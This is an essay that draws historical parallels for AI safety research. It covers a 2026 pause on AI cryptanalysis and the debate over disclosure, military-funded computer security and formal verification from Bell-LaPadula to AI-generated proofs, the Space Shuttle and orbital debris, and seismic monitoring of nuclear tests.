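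Nobody has said officially which ciphers are weak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses. One respected engineer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the target was probably 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was "broken", but added that cryptographers use that word in their own way. The best published method for breaking such a curve takes about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found a method that took 2^100 steps, but a machine doing a trillion steps a second would still need 40 billion years to finish.

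### Delay or disclosure

The argument for delay is strongest for the attack itself. Organisations take years to replace encryption, and the NSA warns that some devices have it built into hardware that nobody can update. If the companies published the method now, criminals and foreign governments could use it long before most users had switched. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, thinks everyone should likewise have waited for experts to assess a different discovery. Late in November, rumours spread that Anthropic had broken the mathematics behind the new standards. Anthropic had shown its findings privately to several cryptographers, and when it published them on 30 November, a review group of experts found no practical threat.

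People in this debate disagree about whether the research should stop and whether the public should know which ciphers are affected. Almost nobody wants the method published at once.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at MIT who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts careful disclosure but opposes a halt. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust ciphers because experts have tried and failed for decades to break them, and that mathematical discoveries do not stay inside one country. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) adds that American consumers and businesses will be more exposed if researchers cannot look for flaws. The two companies, which had agreed to limits, made a similar case in their statement, saying that they test models for this ability to learn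 what the models can do before release, so a long pause would also stop a safety test.

How much a pause achieves depends on how soon someone else finds the same weaknesses. One of Reuters's sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models were only about 90 days behind. If that is right, nearly two-thirds of the lead has gone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, puts the gap closer to twelve months and expects a pause to buy between a few months and a year or two. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third laboratory with a similar model could too. The attack that IBM and the NSA kept secret in 1974 stayed out of print for sixteen years, but it seems unlikely that an attack could stay secret that long now.

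Officials' fear of theft is also a weaker reason for a pause than it seems, because stealing a company's notes on encryption would give a thief one discovery, while stealing the model would let the thief repeat that discovery and make many others. Mowshowitz notes that AI keeps improving during the pause, so codes will become easier to break even if nobody in America is trying to break them. He still supports letting the government decide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said on a podcast that the government was right to make this decision.

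Soghoian, an independent security expert, argues for naming the affected ciphers. NIST, responsible for civilian standards, issued one short statement that named none, and he understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep quiet. Companies therefore have to guess what to replace first, and a rushed change can bring important systems down. The counterargument is that rival researchers would know where to look from the names alone. That risk is real, but it was small once well-known engineers had published their guesses.

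Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew. If it did, it kept quiet about a flaw in ciphers that the whole economy uses so that it could read other people's messages. He has no evidence that the agency knew, and only people with clearances could say. The question is reasonable after Dual_EC. The old damage to the agency's reputation also makes its warnings less useful now, because people who suspect it of having weakened one standard have to decide whether to believe it when it tells them to adopt another.

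Reuters reported that the NSA is considering stricter rules, under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography and the agency would get a first look at any important findings. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Inman's voluntary system also gave the NSA a first look, but in 1981 authors could refuse, and they worked at dozens of universities that the agency did not control. In 2026 the NSA needed the agreement of three companies, whose unreleased models it already reviews in other ways. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

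## Computer security and software verification under military funding

While the NSA was trying to quiet academic cryptographers, other parts of the American military were paying researchers to work out how to prove that a computer system does only what it should. The Pentagon wanted protection against spies, but much of the work was finding design mistakes before anyone could exploit them, which makes it the closest historical parallel to AI alignment research. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) covers most of this history.

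### Computers that several people share

In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Universities mainly needed to keep one person's program from overwriting another's. The armed services also had to stop users with different clearances from reading one another's files. The Military Airlift Command, for example, flew mostly unclassified cargo but occasionally had to keep a mission secret, and it wanted people without clearances to continue using the same computer (Lipner, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, 2015).

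In 1967 the Pentagon asked a task force under Willis Ware, of the Rand Corporation, to study the problem. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), the task force's report, concluded that nobody could build such a system safely with the technology of the time. Officials kept the report classified until 1975. According to its preface, it contained nothing that could not be found in "a well stocked technical library", but readers would take it for official policy.

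Roger Schell, an Air Force major, thought Ware's group had listed problems without solving them, so he commissioned another study. Anderson (1972) reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that teams who tried to break into existing systems had always succeeded. The Air Force was also losing $100 million a year because it could not safely mix users on one machine. Anderson's panel proposed a research programme costing $8 million, about one month of those losses.

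The programme relied on Schell's idea of a security kernel, a small program at the core of the operating system that checks every request for data. The rest of the operating system could then contain mistakes without endangering secrets, since it would have to go through the kernel to reach any data. A small kernel might also be simple enough to prove correct.

### No reading up, no writing down

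Proving that a kernel is secure requires an exact definition of "secure". David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the most influential one in the early 1970s at MITRE, a federally funded research organisation that advised the Air Force. Their model gives every user and file a security level. Its two main rules are that a user may not read a file above their own level, and that a program that is reading a file may not write to any file at a lower level.

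Suppose a clerk with no clearance, a planner with a Secret clearance and a general with a Top Secret clearance share a computer that holds three files. If each works at full clearance, the rules allow the following.

| | Flight schedule (unclassified) | Mission plan (Secret) | War plan (Top Secret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | read and write | write only | write only |
| Planner | read only | read and write | write only |
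| General | read only | read only | read and write |

The rule against writing down exists because people run programs they did not write. If the clerk gives the general a Trojan horse, such as a useful calendar program with hidden instructions to copy the war plan into the flight schedule, the program runs with the general's clearance and can read the plan. But the kernel blocks it from writing to the schedule, so the plan does not reach the clerk.

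Bell and LaPadula proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every change obeys the rules, it stays secure. This made the problem look much easier, because engineers would only have to check each kind of change instead of every possible attack. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described a system for which he said the same theorem held, although it answered any request by downgrading every user and file to the lowest level. Experts disagreed over whether this refuted the model, but it showed that the proof's value depended heavily on how "secure" was defined.

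The rules were also hard to apply. A program that manages a printer has to handle documents at every level, so engineers had to exempt it and then prove separately that it was trustworthy. Information could also leak through channels the model did not cover. For example, most systems stop anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. A program with access to secrets could therefore open and close an unclassified file in a pattern, and a spy's program could read the pattern by checking when it could write to the file. At one bit a second, the two programs could pass a 56-bit DES key in under a minute.

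### What a bank needs

The table's top right corner shows the model's biggest omission, which is that the clerk cannot read the war plan but can overwrite it with nonsense. The model's two main rules keep data confidential but do little for its integrity, meaning protection against improper changes. Bell and LaPadula also let owners restrict who may use a file, which could stop the clerk. Kenneth Biba of MITRE worked out corresponding rules for integrity in the 1970s, but they never received as much attention.

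In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that businesses need integrity first, meaning protection against improper changes to data. A bank wants to keep balances private, but it would lose far more if an employee falsified them. Clearances do not help, because the most likely culprit is someone whose job is to change balances. Clark and Wilson took two remedies from accounting. Users should be able to change data only through approved programs, such as one that records every payment as both a debit and a credit so that the books balance. No one person should control a whole transaction, so whoever orders goods should not also approve the payment.

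The military took the criticism seriously. That October, the NSA's computer security centre helped sponsor a conference on the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. But by then the Pentagon had spent fifteen years building its standards and tools around secrecy.

### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise written description of what it should do. Testing can try only some inputs. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion pairs a second. A proof covers every pair. Software called a theorem prover helps construct the proof and checks each step.

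Academics were already interested in proving programs correct by 1972, but the military paid for much of the effort to do so for real systems. In 1973 SRI International, a research institute in California, began designing PSOS, an operating system that it hoped to prove secure. Its specification ran to 400 pages. In 1980 the SRI team joked that PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system", since they had proved a good deal about the design but little about the code. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40% of a kernel before its project ended.

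The most successful early project used a tool called Gypsy to verify a program of just over 4,000 lines. Each specialist verified two to six lines a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 of them. At that speed, one person would need 33 to 100 years to verify 50,000 lines.

The funding was also unreliable. Senior Air Force officials thought industry would solve any problem worth solving, and in 1976 they let Schell's main project collapse. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) kept some of the research going. Stephen Walker, who ran that work, moved to the Pentagon's central staff and in 1978 launched a programme to persuade computer companies to build secure products themselves.

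Walker wanted the civilian National Bureau of Standards to house a centre that would judge those products openly. When Admiral Inman of the NSA heard the plan in August 1980, he pounded his desk and said, "I will never let that happen." Walker and Inman settled on a centre inside the NSA but separate from its code-making staff. The NSA merged the centre's work with code-making in 1985 and had absorbed its research and evaluation work by 1990.

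### The Orange Book

The centre published its criteria in 1983, and the Pentagon adopted them as a standard in 1985. They were commonly known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. Their ratings for products ran from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. The counts below come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Rating | Main addition at this level | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
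|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control who can open their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels and rules like Bell and LaPadula's | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof, using approved software, that the design fits the model | 4 |

Only 15 of the 76 evaluations reached B2 or higher, the ratings meant for the military's hardest problem. Even for an A1 product, only the design was proved. The centre had planned an A2 rating that would require proof of the code, but dropped it as impractical. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who had built the theorem prover that SRI used, called proving only the design a "travesty of mathematical proof", because a program can differ from its design. Peter Neumann of SRI replied that proofs of code are irrelevant if the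 specification is wrong, so it made sense to look for mistakes in the design first.

### Why Digital Equipment cancelled its VAX kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, began planning an A1 kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. For security, its engineers kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 statements. Digital cancelled it in 1990, although it had done well in tests at customers' sites from late 1989 and its engineers were confident that it could earn an A1 rating.

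Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that the company would lose money on the kernel. The hardware was nearly out of date, the kernel did not support Ethernet networks, and customers were moving from shared computers to individual workstations. Export controls would also have made the kernel hard to sell even to close NATO allies.

Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to earn an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. Government departments would ask for high security when they invited bids, then waive the requirement. Evaluation took years, so secure products were expensive and outdated by the time anyone could buy them, and buyers chose newer machines. From 1987 the government pushed its agencies towards C2 instead, a rating that ordinary commercial systems could reach.

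### The Computer Security Act of 1987

In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that put the NSA in charge of computer security across the government, including civilian systems that held sensitive but unclassified information. Civil liberties groups and members of Congress objected to a military intelligence agency overseeing civilian data. Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the Bureau of Standards responsible for standards on unclassified federal computers and left classified and military systems to the NSA.

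The Computer Security Act of 1987 divided authority over federal computer security between the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Bureau of Standards, but the NSA kept most of the money and experts, and the Act told the Bureau to draw on the NSA's advice. In 1989 the two agencies agreed to set up a working group with equal numbers from each, which critics said gave the NSA back much of the authority Congress had taken away. The same dependence on NSA expertise helps explain how the NSA could promote the Dual_EC random number generator through a civilian standards body.

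### A field built around the wrong problem

The military probably advanced formal verification of computer systems faster than any other funder would have. Computer companies were not asking for proofs, and banks were content with security ratings around C2. The tools were also useful outside defence. In the 1990s, AMD used a successor to Boyer and Moore's theorem prover to check how one of its processors divided numbers. Europeans started later but came to lead in verifying safety-critical systems such as aircraft and railway controls, so the field did not depend entirely on the Pentagon.

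Outside scrutiny was better than in cryptography but patchy. Researchers published their models, argued at open conferences and attacked one another's theorems. But scientists with NSA grants could not name their sponsor. An engineer who described an A1 network system at a 1988 conference had to wait four years to publish the paper. The NSA's centre required researchers to convert approved proof tools to run on one ageing type of computer, and the tools came under export controls. Stephen Walker complained that the people who should have promoted the tools were killing them.

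The harm to priorities was greater. The Pentagon defined security as keeping secrets, so researchers spent years on labels and covert channels that few civilians needed. The definition did not suit the military very well either. Lipner describes a Navy experiment with secure email in which a system based on Bell and LaPadula's model was almost unusable. When independent researchers began to break into commercial products in the late 1990s, products with official ratings did no better than the rest.

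A good defence of the Pentagon's early research is that any proof needs a definition, and that Clark and Wilson had something precise to criticise only because Bell and LaPadula had written theirs down. This argument is weaker as a defence of the Orange Book, which turned one definition into a purchasing standard while experts were still arguing about it. Lipner gives the Orange Book some credit for making logins, access controls and audit records normal, but he doubts that anyone can say whether companies would have added them anyway.

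### From seL4 to the proofs of 2026

In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian civilian research centre, finished proving that the code of a whole kernel, seL4, matched its specification. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), the work took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. That is fewer than two lines per person per working day, no faster than the Gypsy specialists of the 1980s, although the seL4 team proved much more about each line.

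The American military then paid to use it. Booz Allen's *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy* reports that a DARPA programme, HACMS, built software for unmanned military vehicles on seL4. Kathleen Fisher, who managed the programme, told Big Think how verified code protected a Boeing helicopter from a team of hackers DARPA had asked to attack it. A thin layer of proven code kept the unproven software above it from affecting the flight controls, much as Schell had proposed in 1972. DARPA has continued to fund the field. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* lists a newer programme, PROVERS, that aims to make formal methods usable by engineers without specialist training.

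The largest advance came from a company, Anthropic. On 22 October 2026, it announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its Claude models, working with the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. If an AI system makes up false steps, they do little harm here, because a small, trusted program checks the proof and rejects any step that does not follow.

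The proofs establish much less than the seL4 proof did. They show that, under a particular model of the processor and operating system, 239 test programs built from the libraries will not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A library can meet that standard and still calculate the wrong answer. Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the technology, warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

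Kleppmann expects that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, the hard part will be writing the specification. Neumann made a similar point about the Orange Book in the 1990s. The Pentagon could write a two-rule specification because it knew which secrets it wanted to keep, and Clark and Wilson could write one for banks because accountants had spent centuries working out what properly kept books look like. Alignment researchers have no comparable description of what an AI system's users intend, so they cannot yet use a theorem prover to determine whether a system is aligned.

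## Space: the Shuttle and orbital debris

The Pentagon was almost the only customer for early software verification, but American spaceflight has had both a civilian and a military sponsor since 1958, when Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). The law required NASA to publish its results as widely as practicable, and left weapons and military operations in space to the Defense Department.

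The military's programme was mostly secret. The Air Force and the CIA launched reconnaissance satellites, and the government did not admit that the office in charge of them existed until 1992. But *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) shows that NASA was never fully separate from the military. NASA launched on rockets derived from missiles, used the Air Force's test range, and signed some 88 major agreements with the Defense Department between 1958 and 1964. Comparing the two programmes therefore shows less about civilian control than it might seem to.

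### What the Air Force wanted from the Shuttle

After the Moon landings, NASA wanted a space station and a reusable vehicle to supply it. It could not get the money for both, so in 1970 it put the vehicle first. The Space Shuttle then needed another purpose, and NASA proposed using it to launch nearly all American satellites, including the secret ones. According to NASA's history essay *The Flight of STS-1*, analysts expected military and intelligence satellites to make up 35% of future launches, and NASA predicted about 50 flights a year.

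The Air Force was content with its Titan III rocket, so it could set conditions for supporting the Shuttle. It wanted a cargo bay 60 feet long, because reconnaissance satellites are telescopes and longer ones take sharper pictures. It also wanted to put 40,000 pounds into an orbit over the poles, which meant the Shuttle would be able to carry 65,000 pounds on an easier launch due east from Florida. NASA itself wanted the bay to be 15 feet wide, to hold parts of a future space station.

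The demand for cross-range, the distance a returning spacecraft can glide to either side of its path, changed the design most. The Air Force wanted to launch from Vandenberg, its base in California, photograph the Soviet Union or capture a Soviet satellite, and land back at Vandenberg after a single orbit. An orbit takes about 90 minutes, during which the Earth turns 22.5 degrees, moving a runway at Vandenberg's latitude about 1,100 nautical miles (2,000 km) east. NASA needed only 250 to 400 nautical miles of cross-range for its own flights.

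Max Faget, who had designed the Mercury capsule, wanted a Shuttle with short, straight wings. It would fall belly-first through the upper atmosphere, much as a capsule does, and start flying like an aeroplane only near the ground. It could glide about 230 nautical miles sideways. Reaching 1,100 miles required gliding at many times the speed of sound, which triangular delta wings did much better.

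The two histories disagree about how this affected the heat shield. Heppenheimer writes that a delta wing had more surface to protect and that the long glide heated it faster and for longer, which made the Shuttle heavier and more expensive. NASA's essay relies on Alfred Draper, an Air Force engineer who argued that delta wings heat up less. Heppenheimer is more convincing, because in NASA's own comparison of the two designs, the delta wing had a higher heating rate and higher total heat.

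Late in 1970 Faget suggested a narrower bay, and an Air Force major turned him down within three days. In January 1971 NASA accepted all the Air Force's terms. The Air Force would pay nothing towards developing the Shuttle but would back it in Congress, where it had very narrowly survived a vote the previous summer.

The Air Force never used the Shuttle's long glide, or cross-range, for the missions it had described. It built a launch pad at Vandenberg but abandoned it without launching a Shuttle there. The cross-range was still useful to NASA, which also worried about having to land in an emergency after one orbit.

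The White House budget office probably did more than the Air Force to make the Shuttle dangerous. In 1971 it proposed capping NASA's spending at $3.2 billion a year, which, as Heppenheimer explains, left about $1 billion a year for the Shuttle. NASA could no longer afford two reusable stages with their fuel inside. It moved the fuel to a disposable tank beside the orbiter, which carried the crew, and added solid-fuel boosters, which were cheaper to develop. One fatal accident began in a booster and the other in the tank. The Air Force's demands did make the Shuttle larger. A smaller one might have left more money for safety, though NASA could have spent the savings elsewhere.

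### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of *Challenger*'s boosters, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission led by William Rogers blamed the joint's design and the way NASA had decided to launch. The night before, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had warned that the joint's rubber seals might fail in the cold, and their managers had overruled them. NASA was also trying to reach 24 flights a year, although it had never flown more than nine.

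The military had some indirect part in this. Thiokol modelled the joint on one in the Air Force's Titan III boosters, and the Titan's good record gave engineers confidence in the design. NASA's promise to carry Air Force satellites added to the schedule pressure. But by 1985 the Air Force had won permission to buy more of its own rockets so that it would not have to depend on the Shuttle, and that should have eased the pressure.

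The commission thought that NASA's safety staff had been too weak and too quiet. NASA also made little use of fault trees, which reactor engineers had adopted from the missile programme. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, or about one loss per 68 flights.

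The official responsible for protecting the public from stray rockets at Cape Canaveral used a better method, counting past failures. He found 121 in nearly 2,900 launches of solid rockets, about one in 24. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for a mature design. Many of the launches the official counted were of military rockets, so NASA could have learned the approximate risk from the military's record.

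The Rogers Commission wanted a safety office that reported to the head of NASA and did not depend on the projects it checked. NASA created an office in July 1986, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office lacked direct authority. Safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their funding from the projects they were supposed to oversee. Congress's auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990, and NASA had not changed it by 2003.

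NASA's openness helped outsiders learn what had caused the *Challenger* accident. The Rogers hearings were televised, and Feynman used one to show that cold stiffened the seal material by dropping a piece into iced water. In April 1986 an Air Force Titan exploded seconds after leaving Vandenberg because one of its solid boosters had split. The Air Force investigated its own accident, and the government kept the reconnaissance satellite aboard secret until 2011. Nobody died in the Titan explosion, so some difference in public attention was natural. But outsiders could not question the Titan's managers as they had questioned NASA's.

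### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam fell from *Columbia*'s external tank and made a hole in the front edge of its left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the Shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven people aboard died. Foam had been hitting Shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

Some engineers wanted pictures of the wing while *Columbia* was in orbit, and the military had telescopes and satellites that might have taken them. How much such pictures could show was secret, so an engineer without a clearance was in a poor position to argue for them. But the military was willing to help, and had started to respond to a request when NASA's managers cancelled it.

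The Air Force's requirements were at most one part of the history behind the loss of *Columbia*. The delta wing put a long leading edge beside the tank, but a straight wing has a leading edge too, and Faget's original design had no outside tank to shed foam. The investigation board listed the "original compromises" that won approval for the Shuttle among the causes, along with years of tight budgets, schedule pressure, and a habit of relying on past success instead of testing.

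The board found its best examples of safety in the military. It praised the Navy's SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors programmes because the people who set their technical rules did not answer to the people who managed costs and deadlines. Since 1996 Naval Reactors had also taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the *Challenger* accident, while NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers or managers.

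The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks the Air Force's rockets and writes a formal letter when one is ready to launch. The board reported that 2.9% of these launches failed, against 14.6% of commercial ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The Shuttle had lost two flights out of 113, or 1.8%, so NASA was doing better than the Air Force by that measure. Commercial rockets may also have been newer or carried cheaper satellites. The board's chairman was a retired admiral and several of its members were military officers, so it may have been readier to admire military programmes.

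Still, the board's main recommendation, that NASA have an independent engineering authority, does not depend on those percentages. A civilian agency could create one as easily as a navy could. The Rogers Commission had asked for something similar seventeen years earlier.

### How collisions can multiply

NASA also studied orbital debris, which required military help from the start. In 1978, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA's Houston centre published *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites*. They argued that satellites would eventually collide, that the fragments would hit other satellites, and that a belt of debris would form around the Earth, possibly beginning before 2000.

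Collisions increase with the number of pairs of objects that could hit each other. A thousand objects make about 500,000 pairs, and 10,000 objects make about 50 million, so ten times as many objects in the same space have about 100 times as many collisions. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere removes only about ten times as many pieces of debris when there are ten times as many. Above some density, collisions must therefore create debris faster than drag removes it. In 2006 Jer-Chyi Liou and Nicholas Johnson of NASA calculated that the amount of debris in the most crowded orbits would keep growing even if nobody launched anything again.

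NASA gave the Houston group its first money for debris research in 1979. The group soon found that leftover fuel was making the upper stages of Delta rockets explode months or years after launch, and the manufacturer started burning off the fuel once the researchers had pointed this out. They could trace the fragments back to those rockets because the military had tracked the debris. John Gabbard, who kept records of such break-ups for the military's air defence command, coined the phrase "Kessler syndrome".

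### The military's catalogue

The armed services built their radars to watch for missiles, and they catalogued objects in orbit partly so that nobody would mistake an old rocket falling to Earth for a Soviet warhead. NASA could not have paid for such a network from a small research budget. It got the catalogue almost free, but the catalogue left out much of what the agency needed.

The catalogue covered objects about 10 centimetres across or larger in low orbits. Spacecraft can carry shields against pieces smaller than about a centimetre. Pieces between those sizes are dangerous because they are too small to track and too big for shields to stop. An aluminium ball one centimetre wide, moving at 10 km a second, has as much energy as a family car at 35 km an hour. From 1990 NASA estimated the number of these pieces with Haystack, a powerful radar near Boston that the military also used. This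 required the Defense Department's agreement, which it gave.

The military also withheld information. In the 1980s it stopped publishing the orbits of its secret satellites, though amateurs with binoculars and stopwatches worked out many of them. More important for safety, the orbits it did publish were simplified and could be wrong by a kilometre or more, while it kept a more accurate catalogue for itself. It feared that an enemy could use precise positions to attack satellites or to judge how good its radars were. The worry was reasonable, but satellite operators needed those positions to avoid collisions.

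### Three anti-satellite tests

The armed forces also made debris. The figures below are approximate and count only pieces large enough to track.

| Test | Target | Altitude | Pieces catalogued |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, September 1985 | Solwind, a solar research satellite | 530 km | 285 |
| China, January 2007 | Fengyun-1C, a weather satellite | 860 km | 3,500 |
| Russia, November 2021 | Cosmos 1408, a dead spy satellite | 480 km | 1,800 |

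The altitude of the debris matters as much as the number of pieces. Most of the Russian debris fell within about three years, because there is more air at 480 km than higher up. Most of the Chinese debris is still in orbit. The last American piece did not come down until 2004.

NASA learned of the American test only in July 1985, two months before it took place. Its researchers calculated that the debris would last into the 1990s and might force NASA to add shielding to its planned space station. They warned the Air Force, but it went ahead with the test. NASA then advised the Air Force on how later tests could leave shorter-lived debris, but Congress stopped the tests that December. No published record shows that Chinese or Russian researchers had a chance to give a similar warning. The Russian test endangered the crew of the International Space Station, including Russia's own cosmonauts,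 and forced them to take shelter. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out any more destructive tests of missiles against satellites.

### The collision of 2009

On 10 February 2009 Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, about 790 km above Siberia. The collision, at more than 11 km a second, produced over 2,000 trackable pieces of debris.

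Nobody had warned Iridium, because the military used its accurate catalogue to check for collisions only for a limited set of satellites, such as its own and those with crews. A free public service that used the simplified orbits had predicted that the two satellites would miss each other by 584 metres. Those orbits could be wrong by more than that, and the service had predicted passes just as close for other satellites, so Iridium had no particular reason to move its satellite.

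The military had the data but was not using it for this purpose. By the end of 2009 it was checking all the working satellites that could manoeuvre, and it began sending free warnings to companies and foreign governments. The change needed more staff and computers, and a decision that protecting other people's satellites was part of the job, but no new radar or law. Operators also set up the Space Data Association that year to share their plans. According to Payload, a space business newsletter, military trackers are often not told when a satellite is about to manoeuvre. In a 2022 trial, the tracking company COMSPOC used the association's data and estimated that its results were seven times more accurate than the usual ones. COMSPOC sells tracking services, so it has an interest in that figure.

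### Handing the warnings to the Commerce Department

Most satellites now belong to companies, and warning them about possible collisions has little to do with defence. In June 2018 President Trump directed the Commerce Department to take over the warnings so that the military could concentrate on its own needs in space. The work started slowly because Congress provided little money and some people doubted that Commerce should do it, according to ISS Tracker's *A rapid deployment of a space traffic management platform* (2025). The department's Traffic Coordination System for Space, or TraCSS, sent its first warnings to a test group in September 2024.

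The second Trump administration then tried to cancel TraCSS in its 2026 budget, when the system was nearly ready, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Commerce had planned a full release for January 2026. In April it proposed to stop work while it designed a new way to run and pay for the system, possibly with user fees (ISS Tracker, *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS*, 2026). In August the system was still a pilot (Jewett, *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*, 2026).

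More operators joined anyway. The Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026) lists 94 organisations with more than 15,635 satellites in December, up from 17 organisations in February. Fourteen foreign governments also have accounts. The office has published test data with an answer key, so that anyone who writes software to predict collisions can check their results. For years, outsiders had wanted this kind of help from the military.

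A fee could undo some of this. An order of December 2025 removed the promise that the service would be "free of direct user fees". SatNews' *Orbital Tolls* (2026) treats this as the start of a system in which companies pay, but ISS Tracker's *Office of Space Commerce weighing options for TraCSS user fees* reports that the administration had not decided. Charging would be fair in one sense, since satellite companies profit from the warnings, but a satellite whose operator declines to pay can still hit one whose operator paid.

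Some companies are getting the military's accurate catalogue by another route. In September 2026 Breaking Defense reported that SpaceX, which owns most of the world's working satellites, had agreed to give the military observations from its satellites' star-tracking cameras in return for access to the catalogue. The Space Force says that it exchanges data with several companies and that none of the data is classified, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026), but it has not published the agreement or said exactly what SpaceX receives. Other tracking companies worried that they would be at a disadvantage, although they had no evidence that SpaceX had used the data in its own collision-warning service.

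## Seismology: defence money for detecting nuclear tests

In the 1960s the American military paid for a worldwide network of earthquake recorders and let anyone buy copies of the records cheaply, although for decades it kept its most accurate satellite catalogue to itself. The network's aim was to verify a test ban, which means checking that countries keep an agreement not to test nuclear weapons. This is safety research only in the loose sense that it was meant to make a limit on a dangerous technology enforceable. But it is the clearest case of a security agency paying for most of a science and leaving most of it open.

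### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

In 1954 fallout from an American nuclear test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making others seriously ill. Pressure for a test ban grew, but governments also needed a way to catch violations. Tests in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect, but a test deep underground may show up only as shaking in the ground, and about ten earthquakes a day cause as much shaking as the 1.7-kiloton bomb that the United States exploded under Nevada in September 1957.

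That bomb was almost the only evidence available when Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in July 1958, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). The experts relied on P waves, the fastest seismic waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two sides of a fault slide past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. Sir William Penney, who had led the Windscale inquiry the year before, proposed a network of up to 170 land stations, and both sides recommended a system based on it.

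Their agreement soon broke down. In January 1959 the Americans said new tests in Nevada had shown that the first movement was much harder to read than expected, because background noise often hides it. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the right number was about zero. Romney had good records from only two of the new explosions, so a large error was not surprising. Albert Latter of the Rand Corporation then calculated that a country could make a test's seismic signal up to 300 times weaker by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity.

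The historian Kai-Henrik Barth describes how the scientists split largely along national lines over instruments, theories and data. Soviet experts rejected the new Nevada data because the Americans had not used the seismometers agreed in Geneva. In 1960 the Soviet side reported that 660 tons of TNT, exploded underground in Central Asia, had shaken the ground as much as a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada would. Latter refused to believe this without more details, but the report was roughly correct.

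### The Berkner panel

President Eisenhower's science adviser asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner to find ways to improve the detection of nuclear tests. The panel reported in March 1959 that setting off a bomb in an underground cavity would probably weaken its seismic signal only about tenfold. It also recommended far more basic research, because only a few dozen institutions in the world practised seismology. They kept most of their records on paper in their own buildings.

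Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The panel proposed about $18 million a year, some 25 times as much, plus $12 million a year for two years for test explosions. The government spent about what the panel had suggested for seismology, through Project Vela, which ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up in September 1959. The seismic part of the project was called Vela Uniform. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), spending on seismology before 1970 came to $202 million, or about $20 million a year.

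Early plans briefly called for much higher spending. Bates reported in *Vela Uniform* in January 1961 that spending had risen from $10 million in the previous fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million. That rate cannot have lasted, given the total for the decade. The plans at the time also included nuclear explosions that the government postponed.

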